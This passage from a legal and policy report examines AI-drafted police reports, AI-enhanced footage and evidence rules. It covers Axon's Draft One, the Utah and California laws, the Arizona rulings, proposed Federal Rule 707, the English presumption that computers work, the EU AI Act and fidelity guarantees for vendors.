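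EFF wants police to stop using these tools, which may have influenced its claim that Axon set out to defeat accountability. But the central findings come from Axon's own manuals and emails, and Axon's product manager had described the deletion in the same terms.

### The comparison with a word processor

Axon's director of strategic relationships for its justice products defended the deletion by arguing that an officer who types a report in a word processor does not have to save every draft either. EFF answered that a Draft One report, unlike one typed by a single person, comes from two parties, so there are two records, the text that Axon supplied and the text that the officer edited.

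The comparison has some merit. Officers have always revised their reports, and people don't usually distrust a report because its author deleted a sentence. Keeping every intermediate edit would also leave lawyers with too many near-identical files to review.

The comparison fails for the first draft. If Ames deletes a sentence she typed herself, she can explain it on the witness stand, but nobody can ask the model to explain a sentence it wrote. A closer comparison would be a report drafted by a colleague who had not been at the scene and had only read a transcript. If Ames edited and signed that report, Reed's lawyer would certainly ask for the original, and few judges would accept that it was just an earlier version of Ames's own work.

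Officers are not always free to throw away drafts they typed themselves, either. In *United States v. Ammar* (1983), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware told the government to keep its agents' rough notes and draft reports so that a judge could decide whether the defence should see them. Other courts have been more lenient when agents discarded notes in good faith, and *Ammar* does not bind state or local police.

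Deleting the first draft can do harm even if the recording survives, because running the recording through the software again would probably produce a different draft. Axon does not store the notes that an officer types or dictates before drafting, the company may have changed the model since, and a language model can word its answer differently each time it runs.

Storage is not an obstacle, since a 400-word draft takes up about as much space as two or three milliseconds of video at an ordinary rate of 8 megabits a second. The main burden, as Axon's manager said, is that prosecutors would have another document to read and disclose in each case. That is a lot to ask of busy offices, but any rule that gives defendants access to evidence imposes the same kind of burden.

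### The setting that saves a draft

Axon announced that it would add draft storage in December 2025, just before California's new law took effect. According to its March 2026 user guide, the feature is available only to agencies in the United States and is off by default. Axon says this default prevents the system from storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. Only an administrator with authority over the Draft One settings can switch the feature on, so if Ames's department left the setting alone, no first draft of her report would exist.

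When the setting is on, the system saves the model's text as the officer sees it before inserting it into the editor. It does not save edited versions, or the deliberate errors, headers and footers that the software adds afterwards. Staff with permission to generate reports can download the drafts as plain text files and filter them by officer, recording or report. The audit trail records each download and deletion, and any change to the setting.

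This addresses EFF's main complaint, since anyone who has both texts can compare them. The guide also describes a usage report that covers every officer in an agency, which should let a department like Lafayette's see how much it relies on the product. But the usage report cannot be used to track text once it moves into another company's records system, so someone would still have to match each use of Draft One to a finished report.

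A saved draft still leaves some doubt about authorship, because it blends any notes that Ames supplied with the model's text, and Axon does not keep the notes. Axon's guide encourages officers to think of them as an informal memo "for your eyes only". The notes are Ames's own words about the arrest, written soon after it, so they are more likely to count as an earlier statement by the witness than anything the model wrote. An agency that wants to establish who wrote what would need to keep the notes along with the draft.

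Regenerating a draft also makes it unclear which version is saved. Before inserting a draft, the officer can ask for a shorter or longer one, add details, or discard it and start again. Axon defines the saved draft both as the initial version and as the one the officer reviews before inserting it, but these will be different texts if she asked for changes in between.

An agency can have drafts deleted automatically when it deletes the linked recordings. If it keeps footage for two years and reports for ten, it will lose the drafts eight years before the reports, and Axon advises such agencies not to use automatic deletion. In Axon's records software, redacting a narrative when partially sealing a case also deletes the whole draft unless someone has downloaded it first.

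### What Utah and California require

Utah acted first with SB 180, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025. The law requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on generative AI that tells employees which tools they may use, for which tasks, and why they must review the output. The policy must also warn them that breaking it may lead to discipline.

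California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the Penal Code, according to the law firm note AW Attorneys' *SB 524*. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The table compares the Utah act with the final text of SB 524, which CalMatters (2025) reproduces.

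| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents covered | Any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI | Official reports that AI drafts automatically from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation |
| Notice | A disclaimer that the document contains AI-generated content | A fixed sentence, and the name of every AI program used |
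| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the document for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as the official report |
| Audit trail | No duty | Identifies the person who used AI and any footage used |
| Vendors | No limits | May not share, sell or otherwise use the agency's information except for the agency's purposes or under a court order |

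California requires the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." It must appear prominently with the program's name, either on each page or in the body of the text. Descriptions from before the law took effect, including one by KVPR (2025), mention only a notice on each page, a requirement legislators had relaxed before the final vote. They also dropped an earlier requirement to keep every draft, so that only the first must be kept. The act defines that draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under a strict reading, a draft that includes an officer's typed notes might not qualify, so a department that wants to avoid the argument should keep every version the model produces. Vendors may still look at the processed data to fix faults, reduce bias or refine the system, which is a broad exception for a company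 that is developing its product.

Axon's default wording probably does not satisfy the California act. In it, the officer acknowledges using Draft One and states a belief that the report accurately represents "my recollection", which is weaker than verifying that the facts are true. The wording also omits the sentence that the act requires. A department can write its own acknowledgement and footer, but according to Axon's guide, officers can delete a footer before they copy or submit the draft. The audit trail would still show that the officer used the software, but a defence lawyer reading the report without the footer would have no reason to ask for it.

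The California act also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. Without that rule, a lawyer could unfairly offer the model's mistake as Ames's earlier account of the arrest, even though she had corrected it, and California lets a witness's inconsistent statements count as proof. The defence should still be able to use the draft to show where a phrase in the signed report came from.

The same provision may make the draft harder to obtain. California's disclosure law requires prosecutors to give the defence the relevant written statements of witnesses they intend to call, and a prosecutor could now argue that the draft is not one of these. EFF welcomed SB 524 because judges and defence lawyers could readily see which parts of a report the officer had written, but the law only requires police to keep the draft and gives defendants no separate right to see it. Reed's lawyer should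 ask specifically for the draft and explain how it differs from the signed report, or why it might.

The act also sets no penalty for agencies that ignore it and does not require judges to exclude a report that lacks the notice. Its author, state senator Jesse Arreguín, said "we're not going to gamble with personal liberty", according to his office's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*. In practice, a defendant's protection is the chance to ask an officer in court why the notice is missing.

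### Other states, and whether police comply

In late June 2026, Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that "at least two" states had laws on generative AI in police reports, naming only Utah and California. A July comparison by the research organisation CNA adds Texas and Colorado as early adopters of AI rules that affect the police, but singles out California for targeting reports. Other legislatures may have acted since, but none appears to have passed a law as detailed as California's.

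In 2026, Stephanie Pitcher, who sponsored Utah's first law, proposed a second bill, SB 205, that would have gone further. Under the text in the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), agencies would have had to publish their AI policies and review them every year. For each safeguard built into a product, such as planted errors, minimum editing or limits on crime types, an agency would have had to state whether it required the safeguard, did not use it or let employees bypass it. Anyone could then have checked whether a department had done what Lafayette and Fort Collins reportedly did. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause.

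Nobody seems to have published an audit of compliance in either state. California departments were preparing for the law in October 2025, but eleven months after it took effect, there are no public figures on how many save their first drafts. A journalist could check compliance with a records request. The number of reports carrying the required sentence should match the number of saved first drafts, and both should be consistent with the vendor's usage log. Too few reports with the sentence would suggest missing disclosures, and too few saved drafts would suggest that nobody had switched on the setting that saves them.

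### An agent and a chatbot

California's act probably does not apply when an officer types a few lines into a general chatbot, one of the riskiest ways to draft a report, because it covers only software that drafts automatically from camera recordings or dictation. Utah's law covers any generative AI. Neither law covers federal agents, since both regulate state and local agencies.

US District Judge Sara Ellis described such a case in a footnote to her November 2025 opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a lawsuit over immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists in the Chicago area. She wrote that body-camera footage showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description of an encounter and several images, then asking it to write a narrative for a report. To the extent that agents wrote their use-of-force reports this way, she concluded, it "further undermines their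 credibility" and might explain why the reports did not match the footage.

The footnote describes a single agent, and Ellis did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular discrepancy. Agents can write inaccurate reports without help. A federal appeals court had also put her order restricting the agents on hold as too broad, although that decision did not depend on the reports. Her concern is still well founded. Draft One at least works from a transcript of what people said. A chatbot given one sentence and a few pictures has to fill in the rest based on how such encounters generally go, but a use-of-force report has to explain why force was justified in a particular encounter.

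The footage exposed the agent by chance. Without it, Ellis would have had a signed report that looked like any other.

### Two rulings in Arizona

A year later, an officer's disclosure of AI use led to a suspect's release. On 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of driving under the influence. The trooper alleged that the driver had been going about 100 miles an hour on Interstate 10 and smelled of alcohol. The report listed open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in field sobriety tests. It ended with the notice "This report was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and an assurance that the content reflected the officer's own observations.

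After an arrest without a warrant, a judicial officer must decide promptly whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed an offence. Usually the only evidence is the officer's written account. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released a DUI suspect after finding that he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether generative AI had written the allegations, wholly or in part. ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) notes that the order left prosecutors free to continue the case. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the suspect then failed to appear in court on 12 November.

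A lawyer for the Arizona Department of Public Safety told ABC News that troopers must check drafts against camera footage and that a supervisor must review them, but nothing in the notice showed Fenzel which sentences had come from the software or what the trooper had changed. Still, probable cause is a low standard, and an officer who signs a report vouches for all of it, including the parts the software drafted. Fenzel could have asked the trooper to confirm the speed, the smell and the test results under oath, which would have taken a few minutes and made it much less important who wrote the narrative.

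The second case was closer to an ordinary ruling on the evidence. Police in Gilbert, near Phoenix, arrested a woman on 12 November after relatives alleged that she had damaged property and held a knife in front of someone's face. The officer disclosed the use of Draft One. Axon's default settings block drafts for incidents that end in an arrest, so the department had presumably changed them. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel declined to find probable cause for aggravated assault because the report did not show that the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury. The narrative recorded no specific threats and no movement towards the victim, so a report typed by hand would have failed for the same reason. He did find probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the notice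 included so little detail about what the AI had contributed.

Both officers in these rulings were open about using AI. An officer who kept quiet would not have faced the same objection, so judges who penalise vague notices may teach officers to leave them out, unless departments can catch those who fail to disclose. It would be more useful for judges to require clearer notices, with the first draft attached.

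### What prosecutors ask of police

The Maricopa County Attorney's Office responded by offering police a standard notice. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported that the television station ABC15 had obtained the office's email to local agencies. The Phoenix Focal dates the email to 10 November and reports that its sender, the office's liaison with the police, admitted that prosecutors did not yet know exactly what judges wanted. The notice would have officers declare that AI had served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organisation, that all the facts came from their own investigation, and that AI had not established any of them.

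The notice may be accurate when an officer typed the report and software tidied the prose, but it would usually be false for a Draft One report, because the model selects the facts from a transcript and writes the first account of them. An officer who pasted the notice under such a report would be signing an untrue statement, and a defence lawyer with access to the audit trail could prove it. The wording also answers Fenzel's question with another assurance from the officer, though Fenzel had already found one insufficient. A judge could check a notice that named the software, listed what the officer had given it and stated where to find the first draft.

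Other prosecutors have set their own terms:

- The King County prosecutor's office in Washington, whose area includes Seattle, refuses any police narrative that AI helped to produce. Its memo, quoted by EFF, expresses "legitimate concerns" about some of the products on the market and the hope that prosecutors will be able to rely on such reports in the near future.
- The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested a disclosure on each Draft One report before state law required one. The police in Campbell started using the product before Axon had finished building that feature.
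- In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use AI to write reports, the Wayne County prosecutor, whose area includes Detroit, urged police to "be cautious", as Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, reported in September.

King County's refusal is the clearest of these policies and the easiest to explain to a jury. It also keeps prosecutors from defending a product they have not tested. But the office depends on officers to admit using AI, since a finished report looks the same whether or not AI drafted it. If an officer uses a general chatbot, the prosecutor may learn of it only when a defence lawyer asks the officer under oath who wrote the report.

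## AI output without an expert, and proceedings without strict evidence rules

If the prosecutor calls Lind, the analyst who sharpened the bystander's video of Daniel Reed's arrest, she will testify as an expert. The judge must test her method under Rule 702, and Reed's lawyer can question her about it. The prosecutor might avoid both the test and the questioning by having Detective Shaw run the video through the same program. Shaw knows nothing about image science, but could truthfully testify that the program produced this picture from the video. Because Shaw gives no expert opinion, Rule 702 may not apply.

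Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence also allows the output of an electronic process to be authenticated without a live witness, if a qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces accurate results. The other side can still object that the output is unreliable, but the rule doesn't specify how strictly the judge should test it.

Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues in a forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

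A lawyer can question an expert about the software behind a report, but cannot question a printout submitted without one. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a man whose use of ChatGPT to help write his report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit hurt him in court.

### The rule as first published

On 2 May 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment. The vote was eight to one, according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, and did not create a presumption that the rule would be adopted. The committee chose not to amend Rule 702 because it had changed that rule only in 2023, and because it thought a provision about machines would not fit well in a rule that covers all kinds of experts.

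The text published in August 2025 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, if that rule would have governed the same content coming from a person. It exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments".

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

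Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated (WLF, 2026). The exemption for simple instruments did not help much, because it was unclear which instruments were simple.

The Justice Department argued that the rule was premature and said it would rather have no Rule 707 at all. It said parties were not yet offering AI output without experts, and that judges could already insist on one under Rule 611, which gives them control over how lawyers present evidence. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for its first hearing, one witness reported finding no case in which a party had offered a generative model's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied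 that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the committee the same in May.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a search of published rulings finds only cases in which somebody objected and a judge wrote about it, while defenders see what prosecutors bring to ordinary hearings. The witness also searched for generative AI, which excludes older tools such as facial recognition.

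Criminal defence lawyers were not united behind the rule either. In its comment, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the committee to pause (NACDL, 2026). Several commenters feared that a rule about AI without an expert would be read as permission to omit the expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Her argument is stronger, because a party that goes without an expert today faces no clear reliability test, whereas Rule 707 would have applied the test that experts face.

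Others wanted special standards for machine output. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, objected that courts would then apply one test to a program when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did.

### The May 2026 redraft

Capra brought three new versions to the committee's meeting on 7 May 2026. One required an expert to establish reliability before the judge, and another also required an expert at trial. Members preferred the version between a strict requirement and none, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules set out in full in its report that month:

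- The rule would cover products of "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence. The exemption for simple instruments is gone.
- The four requirements of Rule 702 now appear in the text itself.
- The proponent would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
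- The proponent would have to give reasonable notice, so that the other side had a fair chance to respond.
- Facts that a judge can accept without proof would be exempt. Capra's example was a distance taken from Google Maps.

Under the draft note to the rule, judges should consider whether the developer tested the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether anyone independent has evaluated it, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether the other side can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the evidence, unless an expert can describe the training and point to studies showing a low error rate. The note also suggests warning jurors that evidence is not reliable merely because a machine produced it.

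Roth observed that to "provide" an expert need not mean calling one to testify at trial, because experts already give their views by affidavit in reliability hearings. So under the preferred version, jurors could still see AI output with nobody on the stand to question about it.

The definition of AI, taken from a 2020 federal statute, is the weak part. It covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That fits programs that match faces or score risks, but it is an awkward fit for programs that write text or generate images, even though they also work by prediction. The Justice Department complained that its own definition was different, and that many familiar forensic tools now combine AI with other software.

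The committee agreed that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but decided not to start one. Judge James Dever, who chairs its parent body, the Standing Committee, suggested having technical experts and practising lawyers examine the draft first. At its June meeting, the Standing Committee received the redraft for information only.

### The Boston meeting

The advisory committee scheduled its next meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, describes the purpose as deciding whether rules on AI output and deepfakes are necessary and, if so, how to write them.

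The meeting does not appear to have produced a decision to publish either rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project" because of the burden on lawyers, the slowness of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee's draft minutes usually appear with the papers for the Standing Committee's next meeting. The equivalent meeting in 2026 was in January, so a full account may be weeks away.

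Even a favourable decision would take years to have any effect. A federal evidence rule goes through public comment, two committees, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress, and takes effect on 1 December of the final year. A rule published for comment in the summer of 2026 could have applied from December 2028, so one published a year later could not apply before December 2029. State courts would then have to decide whether to adopt it.

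### Suspected deepfakes

The committee has kept its draft rule on suspected deepfakes, Rule 901(c), separate. The draft would raise the standard of authentication when the opponent has real evidence that an item is fabricated. A witness who recognises the people in a video can now usually get it before the jury. Capra told the committee that under the draft, such a witness would no longer be enough once the opponent had made a credible showing of fabrication.

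In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research arm, only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who replied had faced a deepfake challenge. Of the rest, 82 per cent said they would already require some initial evidence before looking into such a challenge. The survey also found a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after fabricating a recording that got someone else indicted, and nobody had contested that recording in court as a deepfake.

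Rule 901(c) would have little effect on footage that the prosecutor admits was enhanced. During the May discussion, the Justice Department worried that defendants in child-exploitation cases would use the rule against AI-generated images. Capra answered that it would not apply when the government concedes that the images are artificial, because nobody is passing them off as something else. The same reasoning covers a sharpened clip presented as sharpened. If the prosecutor did not disclose the processing and Reed's lawyer found out, the lawyer could use Rule 901(c).

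### Three items from Reed's case

Suppose the redraft were in force in Reed's court, and Shaw offered a still from the sharpened video in which Reed's hand is plainly a fist. The still is a product of AI, since the enhancer predicted most of its pixels. The redraft should apply, although the prosecutor would argue that Rule 702 doesn't cover photographs. A person who looked at eight grey pixels and concluded, from thousands of other pictures of hands, that they showed a fist would be giving an opinion that needs an expert, and the still presents the same conclusion as an image. The prosecutor would ordinarily need someone like Lind, along with validation tests on comparable footage, which nobody seems to have published for hands. The still would probably be excluded, as the clip in *Puloka* was. The rule wouldn't cover a still that Shaw had only brightened or enlarged by formula.

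The bystander's phone may have used a trained model to reduce noise in her original video, which would arguably make the whole recording a product of AI. The rule should still not apply, because she could describe the struggle from memory without being an expert. Prosecutors can expect defence lawyers to argue that it does.

Suppose a program analyses Ames's footage and reports that at 03.46 the suspect punches the officer in the shoulder. The picture is nearly black, so that conclusion rests on a thud and a jolt. A person who had not been there would need expertise to draw that conclusion, so the redraft would apply. The prosecutor would have to show that the program works on dark, noisy recordings. Every such system that Mustafa and Husain tested did worst on recordings full of shouting or crowd noise.

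The same summary might state that two people were standing outside a shop at 02.10. Anyone could see that, so Rule 702 would not govern a person who said it, and the redraft might not cover the program either. The gap matters most for long recordings. Police could have a program search 300 hours of surveillance footage and report that nobody entered an alley between one and four in the morning. The value of that report depends entirely on how often the program misses people, even though it sounds like plain observation. The prosecutor could try to use Rule 1006, which allows summaries of recordings too long to examine conveniently in court. That rule requires the footage to be available to the other side, but a defence lawyer may not have time to watch 300 hours of it.

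The redraft would almost never cover the signed report. The jury normally hears from Ames instead, and if the prosecutor reads the report aloud because Ames's memory has failed, it counts as her own record. Its contents are not expert opinion, since any eyewitness could say "Reed pulled away." The redraft would therefore miss the most common way AI-written words enter a criminal case. Reed's lawyer would have to rely on older rules, which require Ames to testify only to what she perceived and the report to reflect what she knew.

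An amendment to Rule 801, due to take effect on 1 December 2026 unless Congress intervenes, would make those requirements more important. It would let federal jurors treat a witness's conflicting earlier statement as proof of what it describes, not only as a reason to doubt the witness. If Ames testified that she never saw Reed's hand, a prosecutor could offer the punch described in her signed report as evidence that he threw one, even though the model might have written that sentence.

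### Where the evidence rules stop

Rule 707 would not help Reed at most stages of his case, even in federal court. Rule 1101 lists proceedings in which the Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply. They include grand juries, warrants, preliminary hearings, bail and sentencing. Most states have a similar list. Other protections apply at each stage, and they are weaker:

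| Stage | What limits a wrong AI output |
|---|---|
| Warrant | The defence can attack false statements in the officer's affidavit, but only deliberate or reckless ones |
| Bail | The defence can present its own information, often within a day or two of the arrest |
| Grand jury | Almost nothing, since an indictment can rest on hearsay alone |
| Guilty plea | The judge must find a factual basis for the plea, usually from the prosecutor's account |
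| Sentencing | Due process forbids a sentence based on materially false information |
| Police misconduct inquiry | The agency's own procedures, and any appeal |

In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), which sets the standard for challenging false statements in a warrant affidavit, the US Supreme Court held that an officer's negligence or innocent mistake is not enough to undo a search. That rule suits cases where an officer misremembered a street number, but it works badly for machine-drafted affidavits, where the typical error is an invented detail that a busy officer negligently overlooked. A judge might call it reckless for an officer to sign a draft without checking it against the recording, but until judges do, defendants have no remedy under *Franks* for most of these errors.

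Notice would also come too late for many defendants. The redraft would require notice of intent to offer AI evidence, but that requirement mainly concerns trial. A prosecutor could show Reed's lawyer the picture of a fist during plea talks, and Reed might plead guilty before anyone had to say how the picture was made.

AI summaries may have their greatest unnoticed influence in misconduct inquiries. Suppose Reed complains that Ames used too much force. An investigator with many complaints and little time could read a summary of her footage, see no mention of force and close the complaint. Nobody would have challenged the summary, because nobody would have offered it as evidence. Few agencies have AI tools for reviewing footage, so the practice is probably still rare. Investigators can avoid this by watching the recording before closing a complaint.

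Hearings before administrative law judges, who decide matters such as disability and veterans' benefits, also have looser evidence rules, and many people appear in them without a lawyer. The Justice Department told the May meeting that it was preparing to survey these judges about forged evidence, including documents made with AI, and hoped for results in September 2026.

### A sentence based on a dead man's likeness

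The clearest ruling on AI at one of these stages is *State v. Horcasitas*. In November 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona, and a jury later convicted him of manslaughter. At sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him, using a copy of his voice, addressed the court with words written by his sister, Stacey Wales. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that the two might have been friends in another life, and spoke of forgiveness.

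The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video and had heard the forgiveness in it. He imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had asked for. On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated the sentence because Lang had relied on the video.

Lang was not deceived, since the video was labelled and everyone in the courtroom knew that Pelkey was dead. Arizona gives victims' families a right to be heard at sentencing, so Wales could have said that her brother would have forgiven the man who shot him, and Lang could have weighed that as a sister's belief. The video instead presented the belief as Pelkey's own, in his face and voice, and a label does not remove that impression. The video's effect on the length of the sentence is hard to determine, because Lang heard a message of forgiveness and then imposed a longer term than the state had requested.

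Processed footage is different because it starts from a recording of the event. An expert can compare the sharpened clip with the bystander's original and find where they differ. Pelkey never spoke the words in his video, so there was no original to compare it with. A judge should therefore be more willing to look at a processed clip than an invented speech, as long as the original is also available.

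The distinction weakens as the processing adds more. If the enhancer drew Reed's knuckles, that part of the frame is as much a depiction as Pelkey's face was, and it has no caption. At Reed's sentencing, a prosecutor could show the enhanced clip to argue that the punch was deliberate, and Rule 702 would not prevent this. Reed's lawyer could still rely on *Townsend v. Burke* (1948), where the US Supreme Court set aside a sentence based on false assumptions about the defendant's criminal record. To win on that ground, the lawyer would have to show that the fist in the clip was false, and the recording may be too poor to show whether it was. Asking the judge to disregard the clip and watch the original is likely to work better.

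### England and Wales: the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a mechanical device, including a computer, was working properly at the time in question unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required the party relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded in 1997 that the section served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in 1999.

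The Post Office scandal showed how the presumption can contribute to wrongful convictions. The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, secured more than 900 convictions for offences such as theft and false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

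Those defendants could have rebutted the presumption, but they needed proof of faults in a system whose error records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. A defendant who wanted to challenge a drafting program or a footage enhancer would face the same problem with its vendor.

The presumption has a further defect when applied to AI. A broken till can be told apart from a working one, at least in principle. But a language model always produces likely text, whether or not it is true, so the tool tried in Hertfordshire was working normally when it invented a "known history of violence". Proof that the program was working properly is therefore very weak evidence that the sentence is true.

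English law has a partial answer in section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When a machine's statement of fact depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate. This would help with a wrong detail that an officer typed into a prompt, but not with one that the model made up. The section also expressly preserves the presumption that a device was properly set.

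Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. Its paper suggested that any change should not cover material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. Under that approach, the presumption would still apply to the bystander's video but should no longer apply to an AI-enhanced version. The presumption still appears to be in force, more than a year and a half after the consultation closed.

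Judges have acted sooner on expert witnesses. In November 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported an instruction that follows a recommendation of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts. The instruction does not change the position of AI output presented without an expert.

### The European Union: regulating the tool

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the people who make and use them, and leaves the admissibility of their output to national courts. It sets strict duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions, and systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts.

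Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. If a decision based on such a system has legal effects for a person, that person can ask the authority that made the decision to explain the system's role. Someone in a case like Reed's has no directly equivalent right in the United States.

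Whether the Act would cover the tools in his case depends on what each one is for. A program that checks a video for signs of fabrication, or flags conflicts between a witness statement and the footage, evaluates evidence and fits the description well. An enhancer changes evidence without evaluating it. A drafting program such as Draft One produces evidence, or something close to it, but its maker could argue that it only prepares work for an officer to finish. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk. A defendant whose charge began with a sentence the model wrote might reasonably argue that the risk was significant, and national regulators will have to decide.

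The high-risk duties were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

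## What a system should guarantee before its output is relied on

The European duties are on hold and the American rule on AI output is still a draft, so a police force that buys these tools has to write its own requirements. It should ask for fidelity guarantees, which are explicit, testable promises about how closely a system's output follows the recording. One example is a promise that at most 1 in 100 statements in a first draft will lack support in the recording. A 'highly accurate' label doesn't qualify, because no test could prove it false.

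### What a vendor can promise

Some guarantees can be absolute because they concern keeping records, which software can do every time. The system should keep the original recording unchanged and log every operation, along with the model version and settings. It should also save the first draft, and any notes the officer typed beforehand, for as long as the department keeps the report. Disks fail and staff make mistakes, so "absolute" means that a single failure counts as a breach. An auditor can test this by picking 50 finished clips and reports at random and asking for the original file and log for each, plus the first draft of each report. The system fails if any item is missing. The software should also stop when it cannot comply, so an enhancer that cannot write its log should not export the clip.

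An analyst can repeat a bicubic enlargement years later and get the same result. A drafting product that depends on a hosted language model cannot guarantee this, because the company that runs the model may retire it. The vendor should instead promise to keep the generated text, the transcript and instructions used to produce it, and a record of the model version.

Other guarantees can only be statistical. Speech recognition will sometimes get a word wrong, and nobody can predict which one. A vendor can promise an error rate, such as the share of statements that are unsupported, the share of utterances attributed to the wrong speaker, or the share of enhanced images in which a hand or letter changed. That rate applies only to one version of the software and one kind of recording.

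No vendor can guarantee that a recording shows everything that happened. While Ames's lens was against Reed's coat, it captured almost no picture, and better software cannot recover what it missed. Nor can a vendor guarantee that a statement supported by the recording is true, since people can say false things while being recorded. The system should display these limits where they matter. A summary of Ames's footage could include the line "Picture nearly black from 03.41 to 03.50, no actions described", and a prosecutor who read it would know to ask a witness what happened.

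### Requirements for each kind of system

| System | Guarantee | Test | When the system cannot meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | Marks every area that a model generated, and has a stated rate of altered detail | Film hands, letters or plates in matching conditions, process the clips, and have people who do not know the answers read them | Leave the area blurred and label it "not determined by the recording" |
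| Stabilisation | Only moves and warps frames, crops nothing, and keeps every frame and its time | Reverse the logged movements and compare each frame with the original | Leave the frames unsteadied and mark the interval |
| Transcription | Stated rates for wrong words, lost negations and wrong speakers | Compare with a transcript that people made from the audio alone | Write "inaudible" or "speaker uncertain", with the time |
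| Summary | Links every statement to a moment in the recording, and has stated rates for unsupported and missing events | Have reviewers list the events before they read the summary, then check each statement | Drop the statement and list the minutes it could not interpret |
| Drafted report | As for a summary, and keeps the officer's notes apart from what came from the recording | Compare the first draft with the recording and the saved notes | Leave a gap, which the officer fills from memory and labels as memory |

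The last column needs its own limit, because a transcription program that marked everything inaudible would never get a word wrong. The vendor should therefore also report how much the system leaves blank. A blank in the right place is useful, because Reed's lawyer would know exactly where to listen after reading "I'm (inaudible) fighting you" but would have no reason to check the recording after reading "I'm fighting you."

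A program also has to detect when its output is a guess, and its own confidence score may be a poor guide, as the number-plate contest showed. Testers can measure this directly by running the software on passages that several human listeners could not make out and counting how often it writes definite words anyway.

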